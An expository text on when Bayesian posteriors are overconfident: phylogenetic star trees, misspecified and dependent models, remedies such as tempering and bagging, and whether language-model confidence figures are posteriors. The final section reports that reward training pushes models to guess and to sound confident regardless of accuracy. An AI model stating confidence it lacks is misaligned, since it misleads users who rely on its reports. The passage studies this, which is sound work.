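Lewis and colleagues propose giving unresolved trees their own prior probabilities. For the coin, we could give "exactly fair" a prior probability of, say, 1/3 and divide the rest equally between a heads bias and a tails bias. After 475 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior would be 0.78 for a fair coin and 0.20 for a tails bias, compared with 0.94 for a tails bias under the prior without a fair coin. The new prior delays the detection of a small real bias but does not prevent it, since the posterior for a tails bias would be above 0.999 if the same share of heads persisted for 10,000 tosses.

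Trees can have different numbers of branches, so Lewis and colleagues use a version of MCMC that can add and delete branches as it searches. Including unresolved trees increases the number of possible unrooted trees for six species from 105 to 236. They found little loss in the ability to assess support for branches that really exist. They also suggest that a biologist who wants to convince sceptics could use a prior that favours unresolved trees and see whether a disputed branch keeps its support.

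The second proposal keeps only resolved trees but makes the prior on internal branches depend on the amount of data. *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference* examines an exponential prior whose mean shrinks as the sequence length n grows. The mean has to shrink faster than 1/√n so that the prior favors internal branches too short for the data to detect, which makes the three posteriors on a star tree approach 1/3. The mean also has to shrink more slowly than 1/n, because the evidence for a real branch grows in proportion to n and a prior that tightened that fast could cancel it out.

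The paper uses mitochondrial genes from baleen whales to test a prior with a mean of 0.1 × n^(−2/3), where n is the number of positions. The mean is 0.001 for 1,000 positions and 0.00001 for a million. With the default prior, different models and types of data gave high posterior probabilities to conflicting trees. The new prior only partly reduced this problem.

A prior that depends on n is odd, since the length of the branches in whale evolution has nothing to do with how many positions someone sequenced. It also lacks the martingale property. *Dissolving the star tree paradox* favors the prior with unresolved trees on methodological grounds, which seems right, since that prior at least describes something a biologist might believe.

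Both proposals have critics. Susko objected in 2008 that choosing a prior to favour a particular point of interest is what people have long criticised Bayesians for. In Kolaczkowski and Thornton's 2009 simulations, allowing unresolved trees did not remove the bias towards long branches. Susko proposed corrections for that bias in 2015. One takes each tree's posterior probability with the data entered twice, divides it by the tree's posterior probability from the original data, and rescales the results to add up to one. This largely removes the advantage of trees that fit over a wide range of branch lengths. It worked very well in simulations, but the results are measures of support and no longer posterior probabilities under the original prior.

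A milder change of prior would not help. Susko found the same limiting distribution for every fixed prior that is smooth and positive near the star tree. Making such a prior wider or narrower changes how long the sequences must be before the limit applies, but not the limit. *Fair-balance paradox, star-tree paradox, and Bayesian phylogenetics* (2007) reports that people see the paradox as a symptom of how sensitive Bayesian model comparisons are to the prior, but only a lump of probability on the star tree, or a prior that changes with n, can change the limit.

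### Whether anything needs curing

One can also argue that no correction is needed. The usual prior gives a star tree probability zero, so a simulation that draws its trees from that prior never produces one. Posteriors of 0.95 are then right 95 per cent of the time at every sequence length, as the identity guarantees. Likewise, if coins' chances of heads are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, 94 per cent of the coins that show 475 heads in 1,000 tosses are biased towards tails. A test that uses only fair coins fixes the truth at a point the prior excludes, and posteriors are not guaranteed to be calibrated when the truth is fixed.

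This argument correctly defends Bayes' rule and explains how the paradox and the calibration theorem can both be true, but it is a weaker defence of the posteriors in published trees. Those posteriors can be overconfident if very short internal branches are more common in nature than the prior implies, even if no two lineages ever split at exactly the same instant and the prior is right to exclude star trees. Similarly, the mint's coins were not exactly fair, but the analyst who expected larger biases was still badly overconfident at 1,000 tosses. Lewis and colleagues point to published analyses in which very short branches have high posteriors but low bootstrap support. They expect the problem to be worst for sequences from closely related populations, where very short branches are common.

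## When does overconfidence grow with the amount of data?

More data usually reduce the effect of a wrong prior but, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), generally not the effect of a wrong likelihood. When the likelihood is wrong, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but around the parameter values at which the wrong model fits best. Its width also may not match how much the estimate varies from one data set to the next.

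Overconfidence grows with the amount of data, at least for a while, when all the hypotheses under comparison are wrong or when the analysis treats dependent evidence as independent. With other errors in the likelihood, overconfidence can stay constant. Suppose an analyst assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when it is really 2. The 95 per cent intervals are then too narrow by the same factor at every sample size, so they contain the truth 83 per cent of the time whether there are ten measurements or ten million.

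### Three behaviours in large data sets

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, later published as *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) worked out what happens when two models with equal prior probabilities fit equally well. They measure each model's fit, at its best-fitting parameter values, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much less probable the model makes a typical observation than the true process does, on a logarithmic scale. A model is right if its divergence is zero, and two models are equally wrong if they have the same positive divergence.

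As the data grow, a model's posterior probability can settle on a sensible value. Suppose a coin is fair and two models start out equally probable. One spreads its prior for the chance of heads evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other spreads it evenly between 0 and 1. Both ranges include the true value, 0.5, but the first model's prior is five times as dense there, so its posterior probability approaches 5/6.

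The posterior can also keep varying at random from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. This happens with a fair coin when the two models being compared are "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", and with star trees under a correct substitution model.

Finally, the posterior can go to 0 or 1, giving one model full support in some data sets and the other model in the rest. This happens with a fair coin if the chance of heads is 0.4 under one model and 0.6 under the other.

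The jump occurs instead of the random variation when the models are distinct at their best fit, meaning that they make different predictions even when each has its best-fitting parameter values. "Biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails" both fit a fair coin best as the chance of heads approaches 0.5, where their predictions coincide. The evidence, measured in standard errors, then stays about the same size however many tosses there are. The hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 are fixed, so their predictions always differ. Each toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of the odds, and the sum of n such steps typically has a size proportional to √n. The log odds therefore tend to move further from zero as the number of tosses grows, in a random direction.

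Yang and Zhu emphasise that it makes no difference whether the models have free parameters. Whether the models are right or wrong matters only indirectly. Two right models both match the true process at their best fit, so they are never distinct, and only wrong models can produce the jump.

### A fair coin tested as 0.4 against 0.6

As before, d more heads than tails give odds of 1.5^d in favour of 0.6. The posterior is between 0.01 and 0.99 only if heads and tails differ by 11 or less. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the difference is typically around 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. With a million tosses, it is typically around 1,000.

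Moderate posteriors, those between 1 and 99 per cent, therefore become rare as the number of tosses grows. They occur in 27 per cent of data sets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8 per cent with 10,000, 2.8 per cent with 100,000 and 0.9 per cent with a million. In the remaining data sets, the analyst is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the two hypotheses. This happens equally often for each hypothesis, although the data contain no information that favours either.

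Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proves the same limit for hypotheses that cover a range, such as "below 0.4" and "above 0.6". Autzen argues that, with a good method, the chance that a false hypothesis gets a posterior above 0.9 should at least fall to zero as the number of fair tosses grows. With these two false hypotheses, the chance that one of them gets a posterior above 0.9 approaches 1.

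### Overconfidence that rises and then falls

Two models are seldom equally wrong. Autzen notes that Bayesian inference looks much more benign when one model is closer to the truth, because the posterior of that model then approaches 1. But this may take a lot of data. Yang and Zhu considered a fair coin and compared the hypothesis that its probability of heads is 0.42 with the hypothesis that it is 0.6. Although 0.42 is closer to the true value of 0.5, with 1,000 tosses 0.6 still gets a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of data sets. This happens in more than 1 per cent of data sets at every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

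The table also shows the average posterior of the favoured hypothesis and the share of data sets in which 0.42, the better hypothesis, is the favoured one.

| Tosses | Average posterior of the favoured hypothesis | Share in which it is the better one | Share in which 0.6 gets more than 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 62% | 0% |
| 100 | 86% | 62% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 75% | 14.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 1.5% |

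Between 10 and 100 tosses, confidence rises by 17 percentage points while accuracy hardly changes, so the gap between them grows from 7 points to 24. With more tosses, the gap shrinks to 21 points and then to 2.

This happens because the evidence has a systematic part and a random part. On average, each toss shifts the log odds by 0.0074 towards 0.42, so the systematic part is 0.0074 × n. The random part is typically about 0.36 × √n. At 100 tosses these are 0.7 and 3.6, so which hypothesis gets the higher posterior is mostly due to chance, and the random part is already large enough to produce high posteriors. The systematic part overtakes the random part only at about 2,400 tosses. If the systematic shift per toss were half as large, it would take four times as many tosses.

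The two hypotheses also have to be wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 and 0.42 as the probability of heads for a fair coin, both values were too low, and the worse one, 0.4, did not get strong support.

Overconfidence about evolutionary trees rises and falls in the same way. Yang and Zhu simulated sequences for four species on a tree with a very short internal branch (0.002 changes per position), with some positions evolving faster than others. They analysed the sequences with the Jukes–Cantor model, which is too simple because it ignores these differences. With 1,000 positions, a wrong tree got a posterior above 0.99 in 3.8 per cent of data sets. This rose to 16.6 per cent with 10,000 positions, then fell to 9.7 per cent with 100,000. With a million positions, it happened in none of the 1,000 data sets.

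Testing only up to 10,000 positions would suggest that overconfidence keeps growing with more data, while testing only from 100,000 upward would suggest that more data eliminates it. A 2008 journal introduction, *Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, described the problem as confidence increasing faster than accuracy, which is true only in the range where overconfidence is growing.

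The simple model also makes overconfidence worse when the true tree is a star tree. It accounts for coincidences at fast-evolving positions by fitting an internal branch that does not exist. In Yang and Zhu's four-species example, the best-fitting length of this branch is 0.010 for each of the three branching orders. Because the three fitted trees are distinct, one of them gets nearly all the probability when the sequences are long. Yang and Zhu conclude that the problem is worse in practice than earlier work on star trees had suggested, because that work assumed a correct substitution model.

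### Counting the same evidence more than once

A likelihood can also be wrong because it treats observations as independent when they are not, as when the same data are entered more than once. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and an analyst who sees six heads in ten tosses mistakenly enters each toss three times. The odds favoring 0.6 rise from 2.25 to 2.25³ = 11.4, and its posterior probability rises from the correct 0.692 to 0.919.

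With this mistake, more tosses reduce the overconfidence. After ten tosses, the analyst's average posterior for the favoured coin is 87 per cent, but that coin is the correct one only 73 per cent of the time. After 100 tosses, the figures are 99.3 and 97.8 per cent. The analyst always exaggerates the evidence by the same factor, but with enough tosses the favoured coin is almost always the correct one anyway.

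The result is very different if all the observations share an error. Suppose someone weighs an object many times on a balance that may read too high or too low by some fixed amount. Averaging the readings removes the errors that vary from one weighing to the next, but not the error of the balance. Let each reading have variance 1, and let any two readings have correlation r. The sum of n readings has variance n + n(n − 1)r, from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so their average has variance

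(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent readings would have variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent observations:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For n = 100 and r = 0.1, the readings are equivalent to 100/10.9 = 9.2 independent ones. This number can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this example, however many readings there are. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on their combined precision.

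An analyst who assumes independence uses n instead of the effective number. The next table shows the consequences for r = 0.1. The intervals assume a flat prior. The last two columns are for an analyst who compares two equally probable hypotheses, that the true value is 0.2 and that it is −0.2.

| Readings | Effective number | 95% intervals containing the truth | Average posterior of the favoured hypothesis | Share in which it is right |
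|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 84% | 77% | 68% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 45% | 97% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 15% | 99.6% | 74% |

Here the overconfidence never falls again. As readings accumulate, the stated probability approaches 100 per cent, but the share of correct answers can't rise above 74 per cent, because these readings together are worth at most ten independent ones. Even a small correlation eventually has this effect. With r = 0.01, the readings are worth at most 100 independent ones, so someone who takes 10,000 and treats them as independent overstates the evidence about a hundredfold.

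DNA positions can depend on each other too. In RNA molecules, for example, some positions bind in pairs, and a change at one favours a matching change at the other. Magee, Hilton and DeWitt (2021), in *Robustness of Phylogenetic Inference to Model Misspecification Caused by Pairwise Epistasis*, simulated such pairs and analysed them as if they were independent. At one fairly weak level of dependence, adding 100 paired positions improved the accuracy of the trees as much as adding 75 independent ones, but increased the precision of the posterior as much as adding 84, so the posterior was somewhat too confident. The paired positions still added some information at every level of dependence, so leaving them out would have made the trees worse.

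Paired positions are more like the copied tosses than the shared balance. Each position depends on only one other, so the exaggeration stays about the same as the sequence gets longer. Yang and Zhu also doubt that dependence between positions is the main cause of the very high posteriors in published trees. If it were, the problem should be worse in protein-coding genes than in other regions, where positions probably evolve more independently, but the evidence suggests the opposite.

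### Model probabilities in economics and neuroscience

Yang and Zhu's theory predicts that a slightly different data set could make an analyst equally certain of another model. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for this in two well-known applications. The first was the Smets–Wouters model, the usual starting point for the economic models that central banks use. The original study compared a base version with eight variants. One variant had a posterior of 0.99, and the base version, which the study continued with, had 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original time series and recalculated the posteriors. In 35 per cent of the new data sets, one model had a posterior above 0.99, but it was not always the same model. Five different models reached that level in at least one data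 set.

The second application used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to find out which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The posterior probability, after rounding, was 1.00 for one region alone. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, a noticeable share of the new data sets conclusively supported a different region.

Some instability is normal even when the model is correct. If every coin has a probability of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6, then 56 heads in 100 tosses give a posterior probability of 0.992 to 0.6. Resampling those tosses gives 0.4 a posterior above 0.99 about 1 per cent of the time. In the economic example, rival models won far more often than that, so the stated 0.99 was very probably too high. But nobody knows which model is closest to the truth, so these studies can't measure the overconfidence directly.

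Oelrich and colleagues also derived the variance of the log Bayes factor across data sets when both models are linear regressions. One part of the variance is large if the two models' best predictions differ a lot, and the other is large if each model is flexible in ways that the other is not. Both parts are larger if the models assume less noise than the data contain. The formula does not directly include how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other.

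### Weakening the likelihood

The most common repair, called tempering, raises the likelihood to a power w below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. This multiplies every log likelihood ratio by w, so w = 1/3 exactly corrects the error of the analyst who enters every toss three times. For the readings from the balance, the correct power is w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), which shrinks as readings accumulate, so a constant power would only delay the overconfidence. The same is true of the fair coin tested as 0.4 against 0.6, because the size of the log likelihood ratio grows like √n and still grows without limit when multiplied by a constant.

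Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a power that shrinks as the amount of data grows. They assume only that the data are close to something the model produced, rather than exactly what it produced. Under this assumption, n observations count as approximately 1/(1/n + 1/α), which never exceeds α. For large n, this is the formula for the effective number with r = 1/α. The analyst chooses α based on how large an error to tolerate. For a coin whose observed share of heads may be off by about 0.02, Miller and Dunson use α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250.

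They simulated tosses of a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads, treating the extra 0.01 as contamination, and tested "exactly fair" against "any other chance of heads". The ordinary posterior probability of "fair" eventually fell to zero, while the tempered one stayed high. When the chance of heads was 0.56, both posteriors led to rejecting "fair" once there were enough tosses.

The drawback is that the analyst can never become certain. When a fair coin is tested as 0.4 against 0.6, both hypotheses are off by 0.1, and setting the tolerance to that error gives α = 50. After 1,000 tosses with 32 more heads than tails, the posterior for 0.6 is then a sensible 0.65. But if the coin's chance of heads is in fact 0.6, the posterior levels off at about 0.98, even after a billion tosses. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their posteriors are sometimes less concentrated than one would like, for instance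 when the model is closer to correct than expected.

Choosing the power from the data is difficult. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared several methods in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, using a regression that left out an important variable. The omission doubles the variance of the noise, so a power of 1/2 would give the posterior the right width. When they chose the power by how well the posterior predicted each observation from the others, the power shrank roughly like 1/n, which stops the posterior from narrowing as data are added. Some methods can also choose an infinite power, which puts all the probability on a single value. Jewson adds that no single power can in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter in a model.

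### Averaging over resampled data

Another repair, known as bagging, is to resample the data as in the bootstrap, compute the posterior for each new data set, and average these posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2020) analyse it in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. If two wrong models fit equally well, the ordinary posterior probability of the first model approaches 0 or 1 as the data grow, while its bagged posterior probability is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. If the new data sets are suitably smaller than the original, the bagged probability approaches 1/2.

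For the fair coin with 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the chance of heads is 0.6 is above 0.99999. The bagged posterior probability is about 0.84 with resamples of 1,000 tosses and 0.66 with resamples of 178, the size Huggins and Miller suggest when the model is seriously misspecified and data are plentiful.

They also applied bagging to the whale genes from the test of the shrinking branch-length prior, using five evolutionary models. For each model, they collected the most probable trees until their probabilities added up to 99 per cent, then measured how much the results for different models overlapped. Jukes–Cantor overlapped with each of the other models by at most 0.2 per cent with ordinary posteriors, whereas the typical overlap between models was 30 to 50 per cent with bagging.

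Bagging usually takes about 100 analyses instead of one, although they can run in parallel. It also makes correct models underconfident. If every coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, 60 heads in 100 tosses warrant a posterior of 0.9997 for 0.6, but bagging gives about 0.97. Huggins and Miller accept that stability may require such caution. In an earlier paper, *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019), bagging did at least as well as the ordinary posterior at estimating parameters and making predictions, even when the model was correct.

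The theory covers only independent observations, which is a serious limitation when the observations share an error. Resampling 1,000 readings from one faulty balance produces more readings with the same fault, so the bagged posterior is about as overconfident as the ordinary one. The older bootstrap has a similar weakness. *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* (Sharma and Kumar, 2025) reports that the bootstrap can give overly confident support to wrong relationships when biologists join hundreds of genome segments into one alignment, because it ignores how the signal differs between segments.

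### Checking the model against the data

In a predictive check, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and asks whether the real data look unusual beside them. This does not change the posterior. In 1,000 tosses, a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads should give about 400 heads and a coin with a 0.6 chance about 600, with a standard deviation of 15.5 in each case. A result near 500 is more than six standard deviations from both, so the check rejects both hypotheses even when the posterior of one is above 0.999.

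Such a check takes little computation when the model is easy to simulate, but it works only if the analyst looks at a feature of the data that the fault affects. Magee and colleagues tried three statistics for detecting paired positions. A general measure of fit detected even the strongest pairing only 18 per cent of the time. A statistic designed to detect pairing, the strongest association between any two columns, did about as well when the pairing was weak, but detected moderate pairing 55 per cent of the time. No check of this kind can find the fault in the balance, because readings that are all too high by the same amount look like accurate readings of a heavier object. To find that fault, the analyst needs a second balance or an object of known weight.

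A failed check also leaves the analyst without a probability to report, because it shows that the posterior is unreliable but not what it should have been.

### Does the fault lie with the user?

Yang and Zhu consider the defence of Bayes' rule that the extreme posteriors are a "user error", because the user left the true model out of the comparison. This is convincing for the coin. An analyst who assumes that the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 gets the correct answer given that assumption, and can easily add a fair coin to the comparison. If all three hypotheses have the same prior probability, 516 heads in 1,000 tosses favour a fair coin over 0.6 by about a million to one.

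The defence is much weaker for evolution or the economy, where nobody can write down the true model. Autzen cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who say they have never seen a social science model that was close to fully correct. Yang and Zhu note that biologists have spent three decades building more elaborate models of sequence evolution, and argue that extreme sensitivity to the model is undesirable in a method of inference.

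Adding the star tree to the comparison would not help in the four-species example either. The star tree is the true tree there, but the Jukes–Cantor model fits better with an internal branch of 0.010 than with none, so with enough data the analysis would reject the true tree in favour of one of three false ones. The estimated branch length would not reveal the error, because it would look like good evidence of a real branch.

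## Are the confidence reports of AI systems posterior probabilities?

The analyses of coins, trees and economies all had an explicit prior and likelihood, even when one of them was wrong. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has neither. People can still get a probability from it for almost any answer, but different methods often give different numbers. The calibration theorem applies to such a number only if it is an exact posterior, which is doubtful for most of them.

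### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney". These numbers could be a posterior, but only over text, because they estimate how a document that begins this way would continue. If a quarter of such documents name Sydney next, 0.25 is the right probability for "Sydney" as the next word, even though Sydney is not the capital. The probability of an answer as text therefore matches the probability that it is correct only to the extent that the documents are correct.

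An answer can also be worded in many ways, and its probability is split among the wordings. Asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up, however it is worded, avoids this problem. Each answer's share of the samples estimates its probability under the model, so the case for calling it a posterior probability is the same as for the token probabilities. With 20 samples the estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.10 for an answer whose probability is 0.7. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.84 and 0.16.

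A model's sampled answers can agree closely and all be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but there is only one.

Having the model judge an answer separately comes closer to giving a posterior for the hypothesis a user cares about, that the answer is correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early method by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that shows the model a proposed answer and reads off the probability of the token "True". A variant uses a token that stands for "I know". But the number still comes from a text predictor, so without further training it reflects how often such answers are described as true in documents.

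The fourth way is verbalised confidence, where the model writes a figure such as "80%" next to its answer. This figure is generated text. The same model might write "80%" in six runs out of ten and "95%" in the other four, and neither figure has to equal the token probability or the share of agreeing samples. The survey reports evidence that models produce such figures partly by imitating how people express confidence in the training text.

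Two studies suggest that a model's written confidence can leave out information that the model has. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters write a near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their written confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers inside the network while it answers. Well-calibrated information about whether the answer is right lay along one direction in the space of these numbers, and written confidence lay along another. The two directions were nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04), which makes them about as unrelated as two directions picked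 at random in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Posteriors also have to obey the rules of probability. If someone gives a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of 1.10 and pay back 1 whichever outcome occurs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models' forecasts for such inconsistencies. They checked whether the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to one, whether an event ever got a higher probability than a broader one that contained it, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked for each probability in a separate chat, more than half of the tests failed for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for the related probabilities in a single chat, the failures fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5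 Pro and to one test in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The confidence figures that one model gives in separate chats therefore cannot all be posteriors from the same analysis. Those it gives within one chat often could be, but consistent probabilities can still be badly calibrated.

### What predicting text does to the probabilities

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The loss for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the actual probability. If a certain word follows in 70 per cent of cases, stating a probability of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61. Stating 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.76 and stating 0.99 raises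 it to 1.39, because the loss is much larger in the 30 per cent of cases where a different word follows.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for why this keeps miscalibration small. Take all the strings of text whose probability under the model is above some threshold. Let b be the total probability the model gives them and a their actual share of the text. Multiply the model's probabilities for these strings by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is b − a. So if the model gives these strings 60 per cent and they make up only 50 per cent of the text, shrinking their probabilities would reduce the loss, which is lowest at s = 2/3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with b close to a.

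Kalai and colleagues compare this with Dawid's weather forecaster, and note that a match at one threshold is weaker than calibration at every level of probability. The match also holds only on average over the training documents. A model could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about football, and the errors could cancel, as they can in an average over a prior.

Calibration in this sense does not prevent false statements. Suppose the training data contain nothing about a certain person's birthday. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, and if it has to name one, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its token probabilities are correct, but its answer sounds as certain as any other. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like this, a pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data,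 apart from small corrections and an allowance for miscalibration. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, observed that later stages of training reduce false statements but also make the model somewhat less calibrated.

### Rewards for being right and for pleasing people

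In those later stages, developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training no longer pushes the token probabilities to match the frequencies. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. A model fully trained on this reward would answer A in every sample, with a token probability of 1, and would be right 70 per cent of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, so q tends to stay below 1.

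The same reward does not affect verbalised confidence, since the model gets 1 or 0 whatever figure it writes next to the answer. It does discourage "I don't know", which always gets 0, while even a wild guess has some chance of getting 1. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such benchmarks is training it to guess.

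Training on human preferences also pushes language models towards a confident tone. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If a confident wrong answer scores higher than a cautious wrong one, training will favour the confident tone regardless of accuracy.

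The best-known illustration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct. After reinforcement learning, they no longer did. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the plots cover only token probabilities. Other work from 2023, cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that the verbalised confidence of models trained on human preferences could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. This fits the calculation above, in which the reward directly distorts the token probabilities but does not change the written figure.

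### Examples in the prompt as data

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and since a 2021 paper by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues many have described it as Bayesian inference. The idea is that every training document has some hidden feature, such as its topic or the task it demonstrates, and that predicting the next word well requires inferring that feature from the words so far. If θ is the hidden feature, then

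P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | prompt, θ) × P(θ | prompt),

where the sum runs over all possible values of θ. The second factor is a posterior, and the examples in the prompt are the data.

The network does not need to represent θ for this to work. A network could be trained on millions of toss sequences from coins whose chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, equally often. After six heads in ten tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.538 for heads, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave earlier. Anyone who knows the two kinds of coin can use this prediction to calculate the posterior probability of a 0.6 coin, which is (0.538 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.69. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the more general question of whether a system that only predicts the next step implies such a hidden quantity, and proposes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that they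 do.

The argument concerns an ideal predictor, and whether real models behave like one has to be tested by experiment. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested several open models, most with up to 8 billion parameters, by reading the probabilities they gave to the tokens "heads" and "tails". With no tosses in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails, averaged over 50 ways of asking. Telling the models what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads had little effect on those with pretraining only, which still gave heads a probability of around 60 to 80 per cent. Models further trained to follow instructions did better.

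Putting actual tosses in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, just three tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though some error remained even after a hundred. Exact updating from a bad prior can leave such an error. For example, if the prior is equivalent to ten earlier tosses with seven heads, then 20 heads in 100 tosses give an estimate of 27/110, or about 0.245, instead of 0.2. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations from Bayesian predictions come from poor priors, not faulty updates.

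Their results also point to a problem with the updates. They gave the models 50 tosses with a 0.75 chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 0.25 chance, and compared the predictions with two formulas. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives every toss the same weight, did not fit well. A version that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor slightly below 1 at each toss fitted some models almost perfectly. This discounting is a mistake for a coin with a fixed bias, because the order of the tosses should not matter. If the factor is 0.9 and the prior is flat, five heads followed by five tails give a prediction of 0.38 for heads, and the reverse order gives 0.62, when both should give 0.5. But giving more weight to recent tosses is sensible if the coin might change, and the coin in this experiment did change halfway through. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models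 were updating wrongly for a fixed coin or correctly for a changeable one.

An earlier test used the martingale property, which is that an exact Bayesian's expected next prediction equals the current one. A tester can let a model continue a sequence with tosses it samples itself and check whether its predictions drift on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on the models of the time in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Filbry and colleagues summarise the finding as a violation of exchangeability, the requirement that predictions not depend on the order of the data. However, a model can violate exchangeability and still pass a test for drift. With the discount factor of 0.9, for example, the predictions depend heavily on order, but the expected next prediction still equals the current one.

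*BayesBench* (2026) compared models' predictions with the exact posterior over 100 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, starting from a flat prior. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt may explain part of this overshoot, because it asks the model to predict the next flip and offers heads and tails as options. If a coin lands on heads three times out of four, always guessing heads is right most often. A model trained with right/wrong rewards may therefore put nearly all its token probability on "heads" even if it estimates the coin's bias correctly.

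The claim that prompt learning is Bayesian is therefore only roughly true. Models update towards the evidence, often by about the right amount, but their priors are odd and the weight they give a piece of evidence can depend on where it appears. An exact posterior for a coin with a fixed bias would have neither feature.

### The four conditions

A language model can violate any of the four conditions for calibration, which concern the likelihood, the prior, the list of hypotheses and the computation.

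The likelihood should describe how the evidence depends on the truth, but pretraining fits a model to how people write. Kalai and colleagues point out that large collections of text contain many errors and half-truths, which models reproduce. The way text enters the network can also make some facts hard to represent. A model receives "DEEPSEEK" as something like D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters, which probably contributed to DeepSeek-V3's mistakes in counting its letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, counts them reliably by spelling the word first.

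The prior should match the mix of questions that people ask. A model's prior comes from its training documents, and even for a coin toss it leans towards heads. Users' questions may be harder or more obscure than the training text, so calibration on that text does not necessarily carry over to them.

A missing hypothesis is less of a problem than it was for trees, because a model can write any answer, including "none of these". A question can still exclude the correct answer, for example by offering only wrong options.

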